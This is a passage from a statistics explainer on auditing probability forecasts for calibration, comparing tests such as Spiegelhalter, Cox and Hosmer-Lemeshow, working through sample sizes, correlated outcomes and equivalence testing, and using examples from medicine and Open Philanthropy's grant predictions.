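where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. It comes from the Brier score, as *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) explains. A calibrated forecaster can expect a Brier score equal to the average of p(1−p), and the numerator is the excess over that, added up over all the forecasts. Large positive values suggest forecasts that are too extreme.

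The weight 1−2p is positive below 50% and negative above it, so if forecasts are too high on both sides, the errors on the two sides cancel, much as they do in a folded record. The five-bin forecaster has a Brier score of 0.172, against an expected 0.170, and a Spiegelhalter z-score of only 0.15. If every forecast is well below 50%, as in many records of rare harms, the weights are all positive and overprediction makes the z-score negative.

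These are the p-values for the two invented forecasters:

| Test | Too high (85 events) | Too extreme (100 events) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled gap | 0.01 | 1 |
| Cox, shift and tilt together | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Hosmer-Lemeshow | 0.24 | 0.007 |
| Spiegelhalter | 0.88 | 0.0001 |

The pooled test and Spiegelhalter's test each detect one of the two faults easily but miss the other. The Cox test detects both, though with a somewhat weaker result for each.

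Simulations support using the tests together. In *Model-Based ROC Curve*, Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2021) distorted a correct model's predictions in ways that left the average at 50%. Even with 1,000 observations, the test of the average rejected only about 5% of these samples, the same as for perfect predictions. One distortion bent the calibration curve into an S shape without changing its overall slope. With 1,000 observations, the Cox test, which tests intercept and slope jointly, detected it 22% of the time, while the Hosmer-Lemeshow test detected it more than 99% of the time.

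Real data from two medical models show that checking only the total or only the slope can miss miscalibration. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, tested a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. Observed deaths were 1.01 times the expected number, an excellent match in total, but the slope was 0.72 because the model overestimated high risks. A model of breast cancer recurrence had an unremarkable slope of 1.10, but recurrences were 1.27 times as common as it predicted.

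The pooled test is therefore the right main test only for an auditor who cares about a shift. In a large simulation of clinical models with many kinds of error, Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, found that tests of the average and Spiegelhalter's test were among those that detected miscalibration least often. The Cox test detected it more often than either.

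### One-sided tests and repeated tests

A two-sided test counts errors in both directions as evidence against calibration. A one-sided test counts only errors in the direction the auditor named, which halves the p-value when the gap is in that direction. For the five-bin record, the p-value falls from 0.010 to 0.005.

A one-sided test would change the verdict under a protocol with a threshold of 0.01, because the unrounded two-sided p-value is 0.0101. An auditor who switched to a one-sided test after seeing the positive gap would report overprediction. But that auditor would presumably have tested for underprediction if the gap had been negative, so the real chance of a false alarm would be 2%, not 1%. A one-sided test is reasonable if the auditor chose the direction before seeing any outcomes and would take no action over an error in the other direction. Few audits of risk forecasts meet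 the second condition, because errors in both directions do harm. A p-value this close to the threshold is a good reason to report the gap and its interval alongside the verdict.

Testing many bins creates more chances for a false alarm. With a threshold of 0.05, a calibrated forecaster will fail at least one of five independent bin tests 23% of the time, and at least one of ten 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with five bins a p-value must be 0.01 or lower to be significant. Holm's correction offers the same protection and rejects at least as often. The auditor sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. If the p-values were 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6, Bonferroni would flag one bin and Holm two, because 0.012 is above 0.01 but below 0.0125.

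Corrections make each bin test stricter, so they can't help detect a bias that is spread thinly over all the bins. It's better to name one main test in the protocol, usually the pooled gap, and use the corrected bin tests to find where the error lies. Naming the main test in advance also matters because an auditor who runs all four tests in the table above and reports only the smallest p-value has made four attempts to find a bias.

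### The case against Hosmer-Lemeshow

Riley and colleagues' guidance, published in the *BMJ*, advises against using the Hosmer-Lemeshow test to assess calibration because its groups are arbitrary, its p-value depends on those groups and on the sample size, and its result shows neither the size nor the direction of the error. It recommends above all a plot with a smooth calibration curve, along with the calibration slope, the overall shift and the ratio of observed to expected events, each reported with an interval.

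Riley and colleagues are also wary of grouped plots. In the heart attack example, nine of the ten equal-sized groups had predictions below 20%, and the top group averaged about 40%. The worst overestimates were above that, where the plot had no grouped points. Brentnall and Cuzick add that, with a large enough sample, a test will reject any model, because no model is exactly right.

Good evidence supports the complaint that the groups are arbitrary. Ebrahim fitted a model of hospital readmission to data from 34,993 patients with diabetes and ran the Hosmer-Lemeshow test on it with between 10 and 2,000 groups. The test rejected the model with ten groups (p = 0.041) but not with any finer grouping, where the p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.50. Two analysts who chose different numbers of groups could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the same model.

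Fixing the bins in advance stops an analyst from choosing them to get a desired result, although it doesn't make the chosen bins the right ones. A grouped test also doesn't have to cover every possible pattern. Ebrahim's alternative, EDGE, keeps the bins' z-scores but tests only for a few smooth patterns across them: a tilt, a bend and a double bend, plus an overall shift when the forecasts were not fitted to the data. It uses at most four degrees of freedom, however many bins there are, and on the diabetes data it rejected the model at every grouping. It is still less focused than the pooled test, and on the five-bin record it would give a p-value of about 0.15.

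Grouping can also protect against a few bad records. If someone enters 3% as 97%, a test that weights extreme forecasts heavily may falsely indicate bias. Ebrahim simulated this kind of error by reversing the sign of a patient measurement in ten of 1,000 records, which swapped high and low predicted risks. When the predictions were frozen, an ungrouped test for the same patterns as EDGE raised a false alarm 31% of the time, compared with 8% for EDGE with ten groups. The protection comes from having many correct records in each bin, so equal-width bins can lose it when the bins at the ends are nearly empty.

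Hosmer-Lemeshow remains useful for errors that vary irregularly from bin to bin, which a line or a smooth curve can't fit. In Ebrahim's simulations it performed much better than EDGE on such errors. But the *BMJ* guidance is still right about direction, so an auditor looking for one-sided bias needs the signed gaps and a test that keeps their signs.

### Open Philanthropy's grant forecasts

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, asks its staff to attach probabilities to predictions about grants, such as a 70% chance that a grantee will have staff in two more countries by a given date. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, published the results for 743 predictions that staff had scored as true or false:

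| Forecast | Predictions | Came true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 10 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 20 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 69 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 86 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 65 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

A forecast on the boundary between two bins goes into the lower one, so 30% counts in the 20–30% row. Prieto drew a 90% credible interval for each bin, a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true frequency if all frequencies were equally plausible beforehand. He concluded that the organisation was reasonably well calibrated, except above 90% and possibly between 70% and 80%.

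The evidence from forecasts above 90% is weak. Five of the eight predictions were true, which gives an interval of about 34 to 83%. That interval excludes the forecasts, but if they averaged 95%, the exact two-sided p-value would be about 0.012, above the 0.005 threshold that a Bonferroni correction for ten bins requires.

In the comments on the forum version, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto, 2022), Charles Dillon argued that the bins should be considered together, because weak signs of overconfidence in five bins add up to decent evidence of overconfidence overall, even if most of the errors are within the margin of error. Prieto agreed and tried three checks. He split the forecasts at 50% and found both halves off in the direction that overconfidence predicts, though their intervals still overlapped perfect calibration. He then calculated an overconfidence score borrowed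 from Metaculus, on which positive values indicate overconfidence. The score was 0.175, but he had no interval for it. Finally, he fitted a straight line through the ten points of the calibration curve. The 95% interval for its slope was 0.77 to 1.00, and the upper end was 0.996 before rounding, just below the ideal value of 1.

He found the straight line the most convincing check, but fitting it to ten points appears to give the bin with eight forecasts as much influence as the bin with 151. Another commenter, Dan Keys, suggested using all 743 predictions as separate data points. The Cox test does this on the log-odds scale.

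Dillon's second objection was that the errors need not be symmetric. If staff usually predict that something good will happen, optimism could push their probabilities up across the whole range, and a check for overconfidence would test for the wrong pattern. Keys had separately suggested testing for optimism by checking whether probabilities were too high for good outcomes and too low for bad ones. Prieto replied to Keys that Open Philanthropy records which kind of outcome each prediction is about, but that only 2% were about something bad, too few to draw a conclusion.

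More bad-news predictions would help separate optimism from a general habit of saying "yes", but the pooled gap is enough to show whether the existing forecasts were too high. The published table has everything needed to calculate that gap except the average forecast in each bin. If forecasts averaged the midpoint of their bins, staff expected about 368 of the predictions to come true and 382 did, a signed gap of −1.9 points. If every forecast was a round number at the top of its bin, they expected about 405, a gap of +3.1 points. The table is therefore compatible with forecasts that were slightly too low or slightly too high.

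Prieto's split at 50% counts against a strong one-sided bias, because the forecasts in the lower half were too low on average, and general optimism would have made them too high. But the scoring may hide some optimism, because the person who made a prediction usually also decided whether it came true. Counting doubtful cases as successes would raise the observed frequency and shrink any positive gap between the forecasts and that frequency. Another 487 predictions were due but not yet scored, mostly because staff wait until a grant comes up for renewal. Prieto warns that these may differ from the scored ones.

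## How many forecasts a bin needs

Open Philanthropy's staff had only eight scored predictions with a probability above 90%. If those forecasts averaged 95% but the true rate for such predictions was 80%, a one-sided test at the 0.05 level would detect the error only about one time in five. An auditor can calculate this chance of detection before seeing any outcomes to decide whether a bin is worth testing.

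### The sample size for one bin

The number of forecasts a bin needs depends on the forecast p₀, the true rate p₁ that the auditor wants to detect, the accepted rate of false alarms and the power. Suppose the auditor uses a one-sided test for overprediction at the 0.05 level with 80% power.

1. If the forecaster is calibrated, the observed frequency in a bin of n independent forecasts varies around p₀ with a standard deviation of √(p₀(1−p₀)/n). The test reports overprediction when the frequency is more than 1.645 standard deviations below p₀.
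2. If the true rate is p₁, the frequency varies around p₁ with a standard deviation of √(p₁(1−p₁)/n). It falls below the test's cut-off 80% of the time if the cut-off is 0.842 of these standard deviations above p₁.
3. Both descriptions must give the same cut-off. Setting them equal and solving for n gives

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1−p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1−p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

If the forecast is 10% and the true rate is 5%, the expression in square brackets is 13.54, and squaring it shows that the bin needs about 183 forecasts. If the forecast is 50% and the true rate is 40%, the expression is 12.35, and the bin needs about 153 forecasts.

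The formula approximates the number of events with a normal distribution, which is close enough here. With 183 forecasts of 10%, a calibrated forecaster should see about 18 events, and will see 11 or fewer only 4% of the time. The chance of seeing 11 or fewer rises to 79% if the true rate is 5%.

NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, derives the same formula for factory inspections. In its example, a manager who wants a 90% chance of noticing that the share of defective products has risen from 10% to 20% must inspect 102 items. A correction for counts being whole numbers adds 1/(p₁ − p₀), or 10 more.

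The table gives the sample sizes needed for 80% power without that correction. The last column uses the stricter two-sided threshold from the protocol for safety incidents.

| Forecast | True rate | One-sided test at 0.05 | Two-sided test at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 153 | 289 |
| 50% | 45% | 616 | 1,165 |
| 10% | 20% | 69 | 123 |
| 10% | 5% | 183 | 366 |
| 1% | 2% | 792 | 1,400 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1,990 | 3,986 |

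Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of forecasts needed, as the first two rows show. At low probabilities, it takes far more forecasts to detect that they are twice the true rate than to detect that they are half the true rate.

### Rare events

This difference is largest when the expected number of events is very small. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 independent events a 1% chance each, so that one is expected to happen. If the forecasts are calibrated, four or more events will happen only 1.8% of the time, so four events are fair evidence of underprediction. But no events will happen 37% of the time, so even the lowest possible count is almost no evidence that 1% is too high.

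To reject 1% as too high at the 0.05 level, the auditor needs 299 forecasts in a row without an event, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. In general, it takes about 3/p forecasts without an event to reject a small probability p. Even with 299 forecasts, the test has poor power. If the true rate is 0.5%, all 299 pass without an event only 22% of the time.

Underprediction is easier to catch because the true rate can be many times the forecast. If events with a 1% forecast really happen 5% of the time, 100 forecasts will produce four or more events 74% of the time. This helps an auditor who mainly worries that a forecaster understates a danger, but it also means that a forecaster can exaggerate rare dangers for a long time before the test detects it.

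Auditors should use the exact binomial test for such bins. Four events among 100 forecasts of 1% give a z-score of 3.0. The two-sided p-value is 0.003 under the normal approximation, but the exact value is 0.037. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test has the same weakness as the normal approximation because it adds up squared z-scores. Ebrahim (2026) explains in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* that the chi-squared distribution is valid only if each group has enough expected events and non-events. A common rule of thumb is at least five of each, which takes 500 forecasts at 1%.

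### How much pooling helps

A record with too few forecasts in each bin to detect a bias may still have enough in total. The table is based on the five-bin design from the previous section, with equal numbers of forecasts at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%, and every forecast is 5 points too high. It gives the approximate power of three ways of testing for this bias, all two-sided at the 0.05 level. In the second column, the auditor tests each bin separately with a Bonferroni correction and reports a bias if any bin fails.

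| Forecasts in each bin | Separate bins | Hosmer-Lemeshow | Pooled gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8% | 26% | 40% |
| 100 | 38% | 62% | 76% |
| 200 | 75% | 92% | 97% |

With 40 forecasts in each bin, even the pooled test would miss the bias more often than not. It would need about 530 forecasts in total to reach 80% power, while the Hosmer-Lemeshow test would need about 720. If the auditor split each bin in two, the pooled test would still need about 530, but the Hosmer-Lemeshow test would need about 910 because it would be allowing for ten separate errors instead of five.

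Banks face the same problem with credit ratings, where each rating class is a bin with its own probability of default. Regulators mostly worry that the probabilities are too low, so they use one-sided tests. Coppens, Mayer and colleagues (2016) warn in *Advances in multivariate back-testing for credit risk underestimation* that the established tests, which assess each class separately and then combine the results, may miss poor performance in the rating system as a whole.

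Tests aimed at a particular error also did better in the simulations in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (2023). When forecasts were wrong only by a constant on the log-odds scale, in samples of 100, 250 and 1,000, the Cox test, which tests for a shift and a tilt, had more power than the Hosmer-Lemeshow test with ten groups. This advantage depends on guessing the kind of error correctly, and a larger sample doesn't help the pooled test detect errors that cancel out.

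### Why a perfect forecaster has a calibration error

Small bins inflate the expected calibration error (ECE). Chance makes the observed frequency in each bin a little too high or too low, and ECE counts both as error because it uses the absolute value of each gap. If the gaps kept their signs, those due to chance would average out to zero.

*Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026), a paper on fitting scientific simulations to data, gives the expected size of the gap in a bin of n forecasts when the forecaster is perfectly calibrated:

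expected gap ≈ √(2/π) × √(p(1−p)/n)

The factor √(2/π), about 0.8, is the average distance of a normal variable from its mean, measured in standard deviations. The expected gap is 6.3 percentage points in a bin of 40 forecasts of 50%, and just under 4 points in a bin of 40 forecasts of 10%.

With five bins of 40 forecasts each, a perfect forecaster has an expected ECE of about 5 points. The biased record in the previous section had an ECE of 7.5. If an auditor removed that bias completely and collected another 200 forecasts, the ECE would probably fall only to about 5, and most of the error could easily seem to remain. With ten bins of 20, a perfect forecaster would average about 7 points.

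Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 forecasts in 15 bins each time. ECE was consistently large, even though the true error was zero. This inflation was worst for perfectly calibrated models. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) also found that ECE depends more on the amount of data as calibration improves, which makes it a poor measure of how much a correction has helped. Roelofs and colleagues tested three correction methods on ten image models, and choosing the method by ECE identified the best one for only three models. Their own measure, which uses the largest number of equal-count bins for which the observed frequencies still rise with the forecasts, identified the best method for seven.

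The simplest remedy is to calculate the ECE expected from chance with the same bins and report it beside the observed ECE. In one example from *Mixed neural posterior estimation*, with 1,000 test cases, the observed ECE rose from 2.5 points with five bins to 5.9 with 50. The chance level rose from 1.9 to 5.6, so the difference between them barely changed. Other methods estimate the inflation in each bin and subtract it, or measure the error on data not used to estimate the calibration curve, as in *V-ECE* (2026).

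### How many bins to use

Opposite errors can cancel in wide bins, but narrowing the bins makes real errors harder to distinguish from noise. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, recommends the narrowest bins that still leave enough statistical power.

His formula concerns continuous forecasts, which give a whole distribution for a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature. For each forecast, the auditor finds the probability it gave to values below the actual outcome. If the forecasts are calibrated, these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so N equal-width bins should each contain about 1/N of them. The largest useful number of bins is

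N_max = n²ε⁴ / (8 × [Φ⁻¹(1 − R/2)]²), rounded down

where n is the number of outcomes and ε is the smallest calibration error worth detecting, measured as the area between the actual distribution of these numbers and an even one. R is the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of missing the error, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a z-score. For R = 0.1, the term in square brackets is 1.645.

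Kipnis's example has 5,000 outcomes and an error that changes from too high to too low and back 50 times across the range, with ε = 0.127. The formula gives 303 bins, with about 16 outcomes in each. With only 10 or 20 bins, the high and low errors would cancel within each bin, while thousands of bins would leave too few outcomes in each to distinguish the error from noise. The number of bins depends on the fourth power of ε, so an auditor who wanted to detect an error half as large could use only 18.

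The formula doesn't apply directly to forecasts of yes-or-no events, where the expected frequency differs from bin to bin and the forecaster determines how many forecasts each bin gets. The trade-off still exists, though, and Roelofs and colleagues found that larger samples needed more bins to give the most accurate ECE.

One-sided bias is easy to detect with wide bins, because errors with the same sign can't cancel within a bin. An auditor needs only enough bins to see where the bias lies and whether the forecasts are also too extreme. The number of forecasts needed in each bin limits how many bins the auditor can use. For example, an auditor with 1,000 forecasts who wants about 180 in each bin can use five equal-count bins.

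### Sample sizes in medicine

Medical statisticians usually plan for precision instead of power. They calculate how many patients would give a narrow enough interval around the calibration slope or the ratio of observed to expected events. An old rule of thumb is at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without, or 200 of each for a calibration curve.

Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, tested the rule on a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. They simulated many validation studies in which the model was perfectly calibrated. With about 100 events, the 95% interval for the slope was 0.46 wide on average, so a typical study could not distinguish a perfect slope of 1 from one of 0.8. With 200 events, the average width was 0.33. The intervals for the observed-to-expected ratio were 0.35 and 0.25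 wide, respectively.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, made similar calculations for a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. The table shows what both groups found narrower intervals require.

| Model | Quantity | Width of 95% interval | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep vein thrombosis | Observed/expected | about 0.2 | 1,379 | 302 |
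| Deep vein thrombosis | Slope | 0.2 | 2,430 | 531 |
| Covid-19 | Observed/expected | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Covid-19 | Slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |
| Covid-19 | Slope | 0.2 | 2,137 | 918 |

An auditor looking for a shift can use the overall ratio, which takes far fewer patients to estimate than the slope in both cases. The slope is especially hard to estimate when the forecasts are close together. In Snell and colleagues' simulations with the narrowest range of forecasts, the slope's interval was wider than 1 even with about 500 events, while the spread of the forecasts hardly affected the precision of the overall shift.

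Riley and colleagues also drew 100 calibration curves, each from 100 simulated patients, for a covid-19 model that was perfectly calibrated. Where the model gave 90%, the curves ranged from about 60 to 100%. For forecasts below 5%, they ranged from about 0 to 30%. With 949 patients per curve, the curves differed by only 5 to 15 points over most of the range of forecasts. With 2,137 patients, they still differed by 5 to 10 points, and Riley and colleagues thought this small improvement might be hard to justify given the cost.

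Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give the formula for the observed-to-expected ratio:

N = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²)

where φ is the overall frequency of the event and SE is the standard error the auditor wants for the logarithm of the ratio. For a calibrated forecaster, a standard error of 0.1 gives an interval from about 0.82 to 1.22. If the event happens half the time, this takes 100 forecasts. If it happens 1% of the time, it takes 9,900, which would contain about 99 events. (The formula asks for somewhat more than necessary when the forecasts vary widely, because it uses only the overall frequency.)

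### Correlated questions

All these sample sizes assume independent outcomes. Questions about the same election, company or war often turn out the same way for the same reason, so they contain less information than their number suggests. The effective sample size is the number of independent forecasts that would give the same precision. If the questions come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between forecast errors within a group, it is

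effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In the earlier example of projects that succeed or fail in groups of four, ρ is 1, so 200 forecasts count as only 50 independent ones. A more typical record might have ten questions about each news story and a correlation of 0.2. The auditor would divide the number of forecasts by 2.8, so the bin that needed 183 independent forecasts would need about 512.

Even a weak correlation between outcomes can greatly reduce the information in a bin if it affects every question. If a recession or a pandemic gives every pair of outcomes among 1,000 questions a correlation of 0.05, those questions provide about as much information as 20 independent ones. More questions from the same year would add little, so it is better to add questions from other years.

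If the record has many groups, the auditor can use it to estimate the effect of correlated errors within groups. They sum the signed errors in each group, square each total, add the squares and take the square root. The result replaces √Σp(1−p) in the pooled test. With only five or ten groups, the estimate is unreliable.

Correlation can also be negative. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability to each of five candidates in an election, and the probabilities add up to 100%. Exactly one candidate will win, so the forecasts and the events both total 1. A record made up of such sets always has a pooled gap of zero, however bad the forecasts are. The auditor should instead include one candidate from each election, chosen by a fixed rule, such as always taking the incumbent.

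### When the sample is very large

In very large samples, which Brentnall and Cuzick warn about, even errors too small to matter can be statistically significant. Suppose 100,000 independent forecasts of 20% come true 19.5% of the time. The z-score is 4.0 and the p-value is below 0.0001, but lowering the forecasts by half a percentage point would change hardly any decisions. With as many forecasts as the nearly 13 million from three weather providers, a gap of 0.03 percentage points could be significant if the outcomes were independent.

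This is a good reason to report the size of the gap, but it can also become an excuse for dismissing a small p-value. *Development and internal validation of a prediction model*, a study of kidney injury in patients with sepsis, reported a Hosmer-Lemeshow p-value of 0.002 in its validation group but considered the model adequately calibrated. It attributed the result partly to the test's sensitivity to sample size, saying that even minor deviations can be significant in moderate samples. But minor deviations rarely produce such a small p-value in a sample of that size. With 500 forecasts spread like those in the five-bin design, a pooled p-value of 0.002 requires a gap of almost 6 points. The study also cited an acceptable-looking calibration curve, which is more relevant evidence.

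The opposite mistake is to treat a p-value above 0.05 as proof of calibration. *The prognostic value of DIC score combined with lactate*, a study of patients with cirrhosis and internal bleeding, states that such a p-value means accepting that calibration is good. Under that rule, almost any model would pass if the sample were small enough.

In one example, Sadatsafavi and colleagues tested a model of severe flare-ups of chronic lung disease on 832 patients, 73 of whom had one. The test of the average gave a p-value of 0.07 and the Hosmer-Lemeshow test gave 0.16, so neither rejected the model at the 0.05 level. But with 73 events, Whittle and colleagues' formula gives a standard error of about 0.11 for the logarithm of the observed-to-expected ratio. The 95% interval therefore extends from roughly 20% below the estimated ratio to 24% above it, so the model could still have a sizeable bias.

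### Testing for good calibration

An equivalence test can provide evidence of calibration because it reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the gap is too large to ignore, and asks whether the record contradicts this. The auditor carries it out as follows:

1. Before seeing any outcomes, choose a margin: the largest gap that wouldn't matter to the people using the forecasts, such as 5 points either way.
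2. Calculate the signed gap and its 90% interval, which is the gap plus or minus 1.645 standard errors.
3. Conclude that the average forecast is close enough only if the whole interval lies within the margin.

This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 0.05 level and requiring both to reject, which is why the interval is 90% and not 95%. The null hypothesis is a gap of +5 points or more in one test and a gap of −5 points or less in the other.

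Here are four invented audits with forecasts spread like those in the five-bin design and a margin of 5 points:

| Forecasts | Signed gap (points) | p-value for a gap of zero | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +3.0 | 0.30 | −1.8 to +7.8 | Undecided |
| 2,000 | +1.0 | 0.28 | −0.5 to +2.5 | Close enough |
| 50,000 | +1.0 | below 0.0001 | +0.7 to +1.3 | Biased, but close enough |
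| 2,000 | +7.5 | below 0.0001 | +6.0 to +9.0 | Biased beyond the margin |

The first two audits have nearly the same p-value, but only the second gives good evidence that the average forecast is close to right. The third would fail an ordinary test even though its gap is too small to matter.

Passing an equivalence test takes a lot of data. With 200 forecasts and a 5-point margin, a forecaster passes only if the gap is almost exactly zero, which happens about 7% of the time for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. To have an 80% chance of passing, a perfectly calibrated forecaster needs about 580 forecasts with a 5-point margin and about 3,640 with a 2-point margin.

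This result covers only the average, so an overconfident forecaster whose errors cancel would pass. To show that the forecasts are close enough across the range, the auditor has to require every bin to pass. With a 5-point margin, a perfect forecaster needs about 310 forecasts in the 10% bin and 860 in the 50% bin to have an 80% chance of passing each. With an 80% chance in each bin, it would pass all five only about a third of the time.

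A 5-point margin is too wide for rare events, because a 1% forecast would count as close enough to a true rate of 5%. The auditor can instead set the margin on the ratio of observed to expected events, such as 0.8 to 1.25. The bin then needs about 170 events, or 17,000 forecasts, to have an 80% chance of showing that a perfect forecaster's 1% forecasts are within that range.

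## Tests that avoid fixed bins or allow repeated checking

In an earlier example with 300 invented forecasts at 25, 30 and 35%, the auditor found overprediction only if the 30% forecasts went in the lower bin. Some methods avoid this problem by using no bins or by choosing the bin edges from the data. Others allow an auditor to check the forecaster repeatedly as outcomes arrive. Most methods of both kinds have less power against a one-sided bias than the pooled gap test, which also needs no bins.

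### Cumulative difference plots

To draw a cumulative difference plot, the auditor sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and subtracts each outcome (1 or 0) from its forecast. The height of the graph is the running total of these errors divided by the number of forecasts in the whole record, and the horizontal axis is the share of forecasts covered so far. The slope over any stretch is the average signed gap there. The graph stays roughly flat for a calibrated forecaster and climbs steadily for one who overpredicts throughout. (Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so overprediction slopes downwards in their plots.)

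For the five-bin record of 200 forecasts, the graph looks like this:

| Forecasts covered | Excess of expected over actual events | Height (points) | Slope of the latest stretch (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1.0 | +5 |
| 10–30% | 5 | 2.5 | +7.5 |
| 10–50% | 9 | 4.5 | +10 |
| 10–70% | 13 | 6.5 | +10 |
| 10–90% | 15 | 7.5 | +5 |

The graph's final height is the pooled signed gap. In the record of 300 forecasts, the graph rises at the same rate through the 25% and 30% groups, where the expected count of events was eight too high in each, then falls slightly at 35%. Drawing the graph doesn't require assigning the 30% forecasts to a bin.

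Two statistics summarise the graph. The maximum deviation is its greatest distance from zero, above or below. The range is its highest point minus its lowest, including the starting point at zero. As *Cumulative differences between subpopulations versus body mass index* (2024) explains, the range equals the largest total error over any interval of forecasts. Both statistics are positive, so the auditor has to look at the graph to see the direction of the error.

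The auditor divides the maximum deviation and the range by σ = √Σp(1−p) / N, the typical chance error in the graph's final height. For a calibrated forecaster with a large record, the maximum deviation averages about 1.25σ and the range about 1.60σ. *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (2020) treats a maximum deviation much greater than 1.25σ as serious miscalibration. *Calibration of P-values for calibration and for deviation of a subpopulation* (2022) calculates p-values by comparing the graph with Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The thresholds for significance at the 0.05 level are 2.24σ for the maximum deviation and 2.50σ for the range, compared with 1.96σ for the pooled gap.

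In the five-bin record, σ is 2.9 points, so both statistics equal 2.57σ. The table compares their approximate p-values with those of the pooled test for this forecaster and for the overconfident one with 100 events.

| Test | Too high (85 events) | Too extreme (100 events) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled gap | 0.01 | 1 |
| Maximum deviation | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Range | 0.04 | 0.63 |

The maximum deviation suits a one-sided bias better than the range does. If the graph only rises, the two statistics are equal, but the range has a higher significance threshold. The range is more useful when the error changes sign. If the low forecasts predict 10 too few events in total and the rest predict 20 too many, the graph falls by 10 and then rises by 20, so the range is twice the maximum deviation.

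The maximum deviation test has only slightly less power than the pooled test. If all 200 forecasts in the five-bin design are 5 points too high, it detects the bias roughly 35% of the time, compared with 40%. It is weak against the overconfident forecaster because the errors at the two ends cancel before the graph has moved far, so the Cox test is a better choice for detecting that fault.

In *Uniform calibration tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*, Bröcker (2022) evaluated a test based on the maximum deviation, using simulated forecasts where each outcome was known before the next forecast was due. With 91 to 728 calibrated forecasts of yes-or-no events, it raised a false alarm 3.6 to 4.9% of the time at the 0.05 level. A test based on a fitted straight line had more power against the distortion he applied to these forecasts. For forecasts of averages, he chose a distortion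 that the straight-line test could not detect, and the maximum-deviation test performed much better.

### Letting the data draw the bins

Isotonic regression assumes that the event never becomes less likely as the forecast rises. It starts with the observed frequency at each forecast value and merges neighbours whenever a higher forecast has a lower frequency. Here is an invented record with 20 forecasts at each value:

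| Forecast | Events | Observed frequency | After the first merge | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 4 | 20% | 20% | 18.3% |
| 30% | 5 | 25% | 17.5% | 18.3% |
| 40% | 2 | 10% | 17.5% | 18.3% |
| 50% | 9 | 45% | 45% | 45% |

The frequency falls from 25% to 10% between the 30% and 40% forecasts, so the method merges those two groups, which together had 7 events in 40 forecasts. Their combined frequency of 17.5% is below the 20% of the group before them, so the method merges that group too, making 11 events in 60 forecasts. The frequencies then rise throughout, so the merging stops.

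The method produces three bins without anyone choosing their edges. Their signed gaps are +5, +11.7 and +5 points, which average +9 when weighted by bin size, the same as the pooled gap. The method therefore keeps the sign of the error. It leaves the five-bin record unchanged because the frequencies there already rise.

*Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) uses this method, which it calls CORP, to draw reliability diagrams. In one example, 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, gave drastically different diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. In another set of forecasts, from the European weather centre's ensemble of simulations, CORP merged forecasts of about 17 to 38% into one bin, and it rained on only 12.5% of those days.

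The calibration curve can be drawn with either of two kinds of uncertainty band. A consistency band is made by assuming that the forecasts are calibrated, simulating new outcomes many times and redrawing the curve each time. The band contains 90% of these curves at each forecast value, so it surrounds the diagonal. A confidence band surrounds the estimated curve and shows where the true curve could plausibly be. Both rely on the assumption that the forecasts are independent, or at least interchangeable. The 90% applies to each forecast value separately, so a calibrated forecaster's curve may leave the consistency band somewhere more than 10% of the time.

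CORP also gives a miscalibration score, which is how much the average Brier score would improve if the isotonic frequencies replaced the forecasts. This score doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. It is 0.006 for the five-bin forecaster, and would be the same for one whose forecasts were too low by the same amounts.

A calibration band contains the whole curve of true frequencies with 95% probability, so a forecast outside the band is evidence of miscalibration. Delong, Gatti and Wüthrich (2025), in *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family*, extend such bands from yes-or-no events to quantities such as insurance claims. For each run of neighbouring observations, they calculate a limit on the true average, with an error rate low enough to account for all the other runs. With 1,000 observations there are about 500,000 runs, so each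 limit can be wrong only about once in 20 million times.

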